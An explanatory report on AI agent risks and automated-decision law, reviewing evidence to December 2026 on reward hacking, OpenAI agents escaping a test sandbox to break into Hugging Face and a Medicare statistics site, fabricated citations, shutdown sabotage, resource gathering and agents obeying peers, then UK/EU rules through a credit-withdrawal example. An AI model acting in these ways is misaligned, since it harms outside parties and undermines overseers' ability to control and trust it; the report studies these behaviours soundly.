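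Anyone can now also pay for an agent that works in an open-ended environment, such as a command line or a web browser, which allows far more actions than any designer could list. The work agents actually do is less varied, however, since software engineering accounted for almost half the tool calls that Anthropic examined.

AI agents often take individual actions without human intervention, but they complete whole projects that way less often. Millions of people can use an agent that takes dozens of steps without approval, and some business agents start and finish a task with nobody watching. But in most of the interactive work that companies have measured, a person chose the goal, answered questions and judged whether the result was good enough. The evidence is weakest for unattended use, which may have grown considerably since Anthropic collected its data.

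A long planning horizon is still the condition these agents meet least often. A coding agent's training usually rewards nothing that happens after the task ends. METR's 27-hour figure measures the difficulty of a task, so it doesn't show that an agent plans far ahead. An agent that runs a shop for a month meets the condition only if its training rewards it for how the shop does over that month. Recommenders trained to keep users engaged for days or longer come closer, but they can only choose what to show people.

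The 2023 statement is therefore out of date for RL-trained agents that carry out open-ended tasks with little supervision. It still holds for agents that companies train to pursue a goal over months in an open-ended environment and then leave to work alone.

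## Which of the feared harms have been observed?

Chan and colleagues expected systems with growing agency to cause five main kinds of harm. By December 2026, developers and outside testers had observed two of them in AI agents, mostly during tests. The other three affect whole societies and may take years to build up, so they are much harder to observe.

In the table, "in use" means ordinary work for customers or the public, while "in tests" includes training and developers' internal evaluations.

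| Harm | What Chan and colleagues feared | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system exploits its reward in a field such as finance or health care, with very bad results | Common in tests, with some effects on outsiders |
| Instrumental goals | A system seeks money, power or continued operation because these help with almost any goal | Seen in tests |
| Systemic and delayed harm | Many minor decisions add up to serious harm | Seen in use with simpler algorithms, conjecture for AI agents |
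| Loss of collective control | People hand over so many decisions that communities no longer govern themselves | Conjecture |
| Concentration of power | The people who build and run the systems gain more control over everyone else | Dependence on a few companies seen in use, abuse of that position conjecture |

### How often do agents cheat?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks where they could cheat by skipping a verification step, working out the answer from information stored near the task, or altering the program that scored their work.

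Cheating rates differ widely between models. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

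Even the low rates could matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the goal should be very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. Suppose an agent meets 20 a day and its choices are independent. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once that day is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. At 4.1%, the chance is about 57%. The real daily chances may be lower, since Gray Swan designed its scenarios to offer shortcuts and ordinary work may offer fewer.

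The nonprofit Center for AI Safety found higher cheating rates with its own benchmark, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%. The next-best model cheated 39% of the time, Gemini and DeepSeek each 75%, and Grok 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated nearly three times as often as in Gray Swan's scenarios. A cheating rate depends on the opportunities to cheat in the test as well as on the model, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often Opus 5.5 cheats in real work.

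Chan and colleagues cited research in which larger models or longer training sometimes led to abrupt increases in reward hacking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend of this kind. AISI's researchers think that how developers train a model matters a great deal, as well as how capable it is. The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models fit that explanation. However, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can also teach models to evade monitors, in which case a low measured rate could partly reflect better concealment.

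Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, in which an agent searches for a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The researchers had another language model review each attempt and flag any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. They treat the resulting cheating rates as minimums because the reviewer may have missed some cases.

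A configuration mistake made one of these tests impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said that the rules allowed it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI does not assume that the models intended to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

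Telling a model not to cheat has mixed results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 2025 results in which reward hacking rose from 80% to 95% after researchers asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Mazeika says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes work.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

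In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines. According to The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*, the agent tried other routes when the site blocked it. The agent viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, but the site held no private or financial data about individuals.

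ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI noticed the breach in August, during a search for misaligned behaviour, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", and that it had spent the time before notifying the government checking the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice were both unacceptable. His government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, review AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime.

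The direct harm was small. But the breach happened during a test, and it affected an organisation that had never agreed to take part.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In other cases, agents worked around security measures on US government websites and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside sites. The users had allowed OpenAI to train models on their data, but not to publish it.

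Some cases involved deception. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that made up earnings figures it could not find and attributed them to the requested source. Another model calculated a correct answer about lake sizes but was supposed to cite a source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that without telling the user.

These cases don't show how often agents misbehave, and OpenAI warned against using the first six reports to estimate that. The company did not present them as a complete account, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The cases also don't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than other companies', since a company that publishes more cases will appear to have more. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports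 that the six largely arose during development and testing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting one another's goals.

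The agents were looking for ways to pass their tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating. But some had read about the test online and warned in their messages that a correct answer might not count unless they had found it in the intended way. The agents continued their attack on Hugging Face for days. This didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents found the answer.

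RL may have taught the agents some of this behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the evaluation. This is unusually direct evidence that RL on whole tasks can encourage an agent to exceed the limits set for it, although it comes from the company's own analysis.

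The evaluation had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But the company had used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring, so a different kind of incident might be harder to detect.

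People had missed earlier warnings too. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were.

OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in RL training or evaluations. It is also changing its rewards so that a model can earn credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, it will address one of the causes, which is that a model rewarded only for success gains no reward in training by giving up on an impossible task.

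Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, also examined the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of their review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. They could therefore check part of OpenAI's account, but not the months of training and missed warnings before the breach.

### Do agents seek resources or resist shutdown?

The early evidence on instrumental goals came from text that models produced. A 2022 study by Ethan Perez and co-authors found that language models with more RL training more often expressed goals such as gaining wealth or persuading their operators not to switch them off. Chan and colleagues cited this study but cautioned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

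*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares how often such goals are pursued by models trained directly by RL, such as OpenAI's o1, and by models trained on human feedback. The hypothesis was that the RL-trained models would pursue them more, and the paper describes a model that was told to make money and turned to copying itself. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL, because training on human feedback usually involves RL too and the models differ in other ways.

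Agents' behavior is better evidence. In experiments that Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. A habit of completing tasks could explain this without any wish to survive.

The Hugging Face incident of 2026 provides stronger evidence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This is close to what Chan and colleagues feared, because nobody had told the agents to acquire broadly useful resources. But the agents were doing hacking tasks, where such access obviously helps, so their behavior is less surprising than it would be in an agent asked to edit a spreadsheet.

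An unreleased OpenAI model added instructions, including "You do not answer to corporations or governments," to the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI found 27 altered summaries. The quoted instruction is poor evidence that the model wanted independence, since language models can imitate almost any character. It is still a safety problem because a model that reads it later may follow it.

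None of this evidence involves an agent that accumulated money or power over a long period in ordinary use. Such behaviour would be easier to recognise as the pursuit of an instrumental goal than a short series of actions during a test.

### Are teams of agents less safe?

Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams did less checking, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

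Making one member responsible, a common remedy in human teams, may therefore work for AI agents too. But the agents in the study were supposed to work together. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to work separately formed a group on their own, so OpenAI had no chance to appoint a safety lead.

One agent in that group recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong and stopped. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and it treated this message as authorisation. Agents need to distinguish a user's permission from another agent's encouragement, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

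Other agents resisted the pressure. Some called the activity unethical and refused to join in, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected. Agents in groups do not always become less careful, but a few willing members are enough for a group to cause harm.

### Harms that build up slowly

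Of the feared harms, systemic harm is the best documented in simpler algorithms, such as the hospital program that gave Black patients less help than equally ill White patients. The evidence is less clear for social media recommenders. Chan and colleagues noted that researchers suspect social media of contributing to mental-health problems, political polarisation and the spread of fake news, but have found evidence both for and against this.

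There is very little evidence about systemic harm from AI agents, partly because small effects are hard to detect. Suppose companies use agents to buy supplies, and the agents pay 1% too much on average. If the prices of comparable purchases typically vary by 30%, the number of purchases an investigator would need from agents, and again from people, is about

16 × (30 / 1)² = 14,400

to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The investigator would also have to make sure that agents and people were buying similar things.

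*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies that use agents keep records, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. These records would help most after a specific event such as a break-in. Harm that builds slowly may never produce an event that prompts an investigation. One company's logs also cover only its own agents, while a general rise in prices may involve agents from many companies.

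OpenAI has published a harmless example of an effect that spread gradually. According to MIRI, one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models it trained learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those models' writing to train newer models, and several became fixated on such creatures. The goblins were easy to notice, but a slight bias in financial advice could spread in the same way and be much harder to detect.

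Chan and colleagues suggested looking for such effects with simulations and small studies before releasing a system. They warned that finding no harm in a small study does not prove that a system is safe.

### Who ends up in control?

Chan and colleagues used "loss of collective control" to mean something broader than a company losing control of its agents for a few days. A government might give an AI system authority over taxation, or many organisations might each delegate a few more decisions because the risk to any one of them seems small. People might then be unable to understand why the systems made their decisions, and Chan and colleagues considered that understanding essential to self-government. They stressed that this outcome is not inevitable, because people would have to choose to hand over the power.

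There is no good evidence that people have gradually delegated their decisions to AI agents. In the interactive work that Anthropic studied, people still made most decisions about what to do. However, gradual delegation would be hard to recognise from data about individual sessions, because every session could look reasonable. A better measure would be whether an organisation could resume making a decision itself after leaving it to agents for several years.

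The evidence for concentration of power is stronger. Chan and colleagues expected large companies to benefit most from agentic systems because they can afford to train the largest models. They also worried that a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and academics would gain influence as society came to rely more on their systems. Almost all the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index depended on three companies' models, but customers can still switch between the three, so this does not prove that any of them has gained political power.

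Control over information is a more concrete concern. Global News, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 but chose not to disclose it. The company made that decision alone, and the public learned of the episode from Reuters. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

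### The case that most use is low-risk

Most of what agents do is much less dramatic than these incidents, and very few of the tool calls Anthropic examined appeared irreversible. OpenAI's worst incident is a poor guide to what a customer should expect because it involved an unreleased model, reduced safeguards and hacking tasks.

This is a good argument about the risk to customers, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had chosen to use the agents that entered their systems. Their risk depends on how carefully AI companies run tests as well as on how safe the finished products are.

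In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

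If limited capability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve. The low rating for July 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the risk from later models, unless better safeguards or training replace that protection.

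## Do the rules written for automated decisions cover these systems?

Laws on automated decision-making (ADM) apply when a machine wholly or mainly makes a decision about a person that seriously affects them. An automated loan refusal clearly counts. It is less clear how these laws apply to an agent that takes hundreds of steps, most of them trivial, towards a goal that doesn't mention any particular person.

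### What the laws apply to

In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Even then, the company must protect the person's rights, for example by letting them ask for human intervention.

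The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rules easily, because one company can calculate a score and leave the final decision to another. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave only a general outline and withheld the details as trade secrets.

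SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision, because lenders decided for themselves what to do with its scores. The court disagreed, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract, the National Law Review reports. The court noted that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if it accepted SCHUFA's argument, because the lender usually could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

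The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Companies must give people information about the decision, let them give their views on it, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health information.

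California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Human review exempts a decision from the rules only if the reviewer can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

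The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems by their intended purpose. It classes systems meant to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone these duties for credit scorers and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A general-purpose office agent might not be high-risk when a developer sells it, but a company that repurposes it to assess borrowers can take on the developer's duties.

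### An agent that takes 400 steps

Suppose a furniture shop lets customers pay in instalments. It tells an agent to cut late payments and gives it access to customer accounts, email and credit settings. The agent takes 400 steps:

| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–90 | Reads payment records and old messages |
| 91–140 | Writes and runs a program that estimates who will pay late, then marks one customer as high-risk |
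| 141–310 | Sends reminders and reads the replies. At step 212 the customer writes that she is in hospital and will pay next month, and the agent records "unable to pay" |
| 311 | Withdraws her credit |
| 312–400 | Updates other accounts and writes a summary for the manager |

Step 311 is the obvious candidate for the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has draft guidance on the new law. Under its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a system makes a decision when it evaluates personal information, but not when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. If the manager had told the agent to withdraw credit after three missed payments, the decision would have been the manager's, but the manager set only a goal. The effect is probably significant, because the ICO lists creditworthiness among the things to consider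 when judging significance.

The SCHUFA ruling suggests that the agent may have made an earlier decision when it marked the customer as high-risk. That depends on how often it withdrew credit from the customers it marked. If it did so for 97 of every 100, it was drawing strongly on the mark. If it did so for only 20, other information mattered more. The court did not set a percentage.

In October 2026, the ICO asked organisations for evidence about how they handle the data protection risks of AI agents, and set out its current expectations. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to assess whether the automated decision-making rules apply across an agent's whole workflow, because several decisions can together have a significant effect. Human input at one point in the workflow does not necessarily make the outcome a human decision.

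This approach is the most sensible of the three. It treats the withdrawal as the outcome and the earlier steps as part of the reasons for it, so a company cannot avoid the law by dividing a decision into pieces too small to be covered. But it can be hard to tell where a workflow begins and ends. If the agent keeps the program it wrote and uses it again in six months, its original choice of risk factors will affect customers who were not part of this task.

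### Who can explain the decision?

The shop must explain what happened to this particular customer. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. The shop should be able to say which factors contributed to the result and whether another organisation's data influenced it. It should also have an audit trail of the key decision points and understand why the system rejected any alternatives it considered.

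A log of 400 steps records what the agent did, but not which steps affected the outcome. The shop has the log but didn't train the model, and the developer, which knows how the model was trained, has probably never heard of the customer. The agent could write an explanation, but the explanation might leave out what mattered, just as the models that AISI tested often failed to mention their cheating.

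The shop could learn more by experiment. If it saved the agent's state just before step 212, it could run the remaining steps in a copy of its systems that cannot affect real customers, 20 times with the hospital message and 20 times without it. If the agent withdrew credit 18 times with the message and 3 times without it, the message was probably a major reason.

That result would create another legal problem because the message contains health information. UK law allows automated decisions based even partly on such information only under narrow conditions, such as the customer's explicit consent. The shop never planned to use health information, but the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agentic AI, warned that agents may use or infer sensitive information even when their purpose doesn't require it.

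### What would a person review?

UK law distinguishes between human involvement, which happens before a decision takes effect, and human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. A decision with meaningful human involvement is not solely automated, so the safeguards for automated decision-making don't apply. This gives companies a reason to add a token reviewer.

The ICO's draft guidance is meant to prevent this. Reviewers should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. They must do this for each decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular customer.

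Suppose the agent pauses at step 311 and shows the manager one line: "High risk, unable to pay. Withdraw credit?" The manager can refuse but doesn't know about the hospital or the promise to pay, so approving the request would not be a meaningful review. Checking all 400 steps would be more thorough, but at 30 seconds each it would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the manager would probably stop paying attention.

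A better design would pause before any step that affects a customer's rights and show the manager the original messages, the payment history and the basis for the risk mark. Reviewing these might take ten minutes. The pause would work well for withdrawing credit, but less well for harm that comes from many small actions, such as badly timed reminders.

If no one reviewed the decision beforehand, the customer could still ask for a review afterwards. The shop would normally have to respond within a month, or within three if the request was complex. A reviewer could restore her credit, but by then the agent might also have cancelled an order or saved "unable to pay" for use in other tasks. A full correction would have to undo those effects too.

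### What regulators expect of agents

The ICO places responsibility on the organisations that develop and use agents. In its January report, it rejects the idea that agents are legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for mistakes. These organisations may not control everything an agent does, but they still choose whether to use it and how much risk to accept. In an October press release, the ICO said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

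Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several companies are involved. Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal information. Legal 500 reports that some developers accept this role only for their initial development, maintenance and security work, and say other companies are controllers for everything after that. The ICO wants a broader interpretation and says whoever sets an agent's permissions and access controls may take on a controller's duties. In the furniture shop's case, that could include both the shop and the company that supplied the agent.

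These statements show how the ICO is thinking, but most have little legal force of their own. The ICO says its January report is not guidance, and *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) points out that nothing in the October document is binding. The ICO published the ADM guidance in March as a draft for consultation. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) acknowledges that agents raise new questions about how the law applies, and says the ICO plans to publish guidance on them in spring 2027. The ICO is also developing a statutory code on AI and ADM.

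Companies also struggle to follow the existing rules with simpler systems. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers, it found that many were probably making solely automated decisions about applicants without realising it. Such employers are unlikely to notice an important decision among an agent's 400 steps.

### Checking the goal as well as the decision

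Reviewing one customer's case might not reveal that the shop gave the agent a bad goal. The easiest way to cut late payments is to withdraw credit from everyone who might pay late, including customers who would have paid a week later. Even if every customer who lost credit got a clear explanation and a careful review, the policy could still be bad.

The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022 address this problem. Designers would record the kinds of feedback a system uses, the performance measures they considered, and why they chose its actions, rewards and sources of information. They would also say when they would update the report, for example after a performance evaluation. Gilbert and colleagues wanted the reports to let outside auditors check these choices and let people affected challenge them in court.

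The shop would report that the agent's goal counts late payments but not customers who lose their credit, and that the agent may change credit settings. A regulator could spot the problem before any customer lost credit.

But a Reward Report describes what designers asked for, which may differ from what the system learned to do. Regular updates would help, because auditors could compare the stated goal with the agent's behaviour. With language-model agents, the information is also divided between companies. The developer chose the rewards used in training and the shop chose the goal and permissions, so a complete report would need a part from each. Developers may also want to keep their rewards secret, as SCHUFA did with its scoring method.

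### Limiting agency

Another approach is to restrict what kinds of agents companies can use or build. Chan and colleagues raised the possibility of barring companies in certain sectors from using systems above a set level of agency. Lending might be one of those sectors, because mistakes can do lasting damage to people who have little power to object.

The main difficulty is that the four characteristics of agency have no agreed weights, and a company can change an agent's directness of impact by switching approvals on or off. A regulator could avoid needing a single score by banning particular combinations, such as an agent both assessing borrowers and withdrawing their credit without approval. Such bans would be easier to enforce, though regulators would have to predict which combinations are dangerous.

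Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and three co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, went further in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), proposing that governments prevent developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They argue that an agent trained to maximise reward over a long period has an incentive to take control of that reward and stop people from withholding it. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent could itself be dangerous.

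The proposal requires regulators to identify such an agent before anyone has built it. Cohen and his co-authors suggested estimating which resources, such as computing power, would be enough to produce dangerous capabilities. Accurate estimates are hard to make because the same model can perform much better with different software around it. The proposal also targets agents that plan over long periods, whereas developers usually train today's coding agents on tasks that end within hours, so it might exclude many agents that can already cause harm. Still, if Cohen and his co-authors are right about testing, waiting for clear evidence of danger would be a poor alternative.

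In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face focused on autonomy instead of planning. They argued that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Under their proposal, an agent could still write code within limits, as the furniture shop's agent did.

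The best reply is that good controls might make greater autonomy acceptable. The ICO's January report cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel as suggesting that proper constraints might avoid the loss of control, although they too consider full autonomy an undesirable goal. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an agent that reliably stays within its constraints would not be fully autonomous by Mitchell and her colleagues' definition. It is harder to know whether the constraints will hold. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a ban on intentionally building unconstrained agents might not have prevented the incident.

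Neither ban would have helped the furniture shop's customer, because the agent that withdrew her credit worked on one limited task and stayed within the permissions the shop had given it. A Reward Report and a requirement for approval before credit changes would probably do more good in cases like hers.

### Where the rules stop

Laws on automated decision-making cover agents reasonably well when the result is an identifiable, serious decision about one person. The legal test doesn't depend on whether the system was trained by reinforcement learning, and the company keeps its duties even when an agent chooses its own steps. The furniture shop would have to answer for withdrawing credit whether it used a simple formula or an agent.

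The laws are harder to apply when harm builds up gradually. In the ICO's draft guidance, a video service's automated recommendation counts as a decision but usually isn't significant enough for the ADM rules to apply. A children's game that profiles players and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing probably does qualify, because it manipulates their choices. An RL recommender that slowly changes an adult's tastes falls between these examples. Each recommendation may be harmless, and the user may never know there is anything to contest.

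The ICO's new work on agents may not settle such cases. The National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the ICO's October call for evidence defined an agent as a system based on a large language model. A recommender trained only by RL would not meet that definition, even if it planned far ahead. The ordinary ADM rules would still apply to it, but guidance written for agents might not.

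Laws on automated decision-making do not cover harm that involves no decision about a person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and a right to have a human reconsider a decision offers little protection against that kind of break-in. Other data protection duties may apply if an agent accesses personal information, and the ICO has made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent testing and use of agents.

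The same is true of harms to society as a whole. The ICO's January report explicitly leaves out job losses, effects on competition and "collective disempowerment", which is close to what Chan and colleagues called loss of collective control. Other laws may deal with some of these problems. Competition law, for example, may apply if agents push up prices. But an individual's right to an explanation would not reveal a gradual handover of decisions across thousands of organisations.
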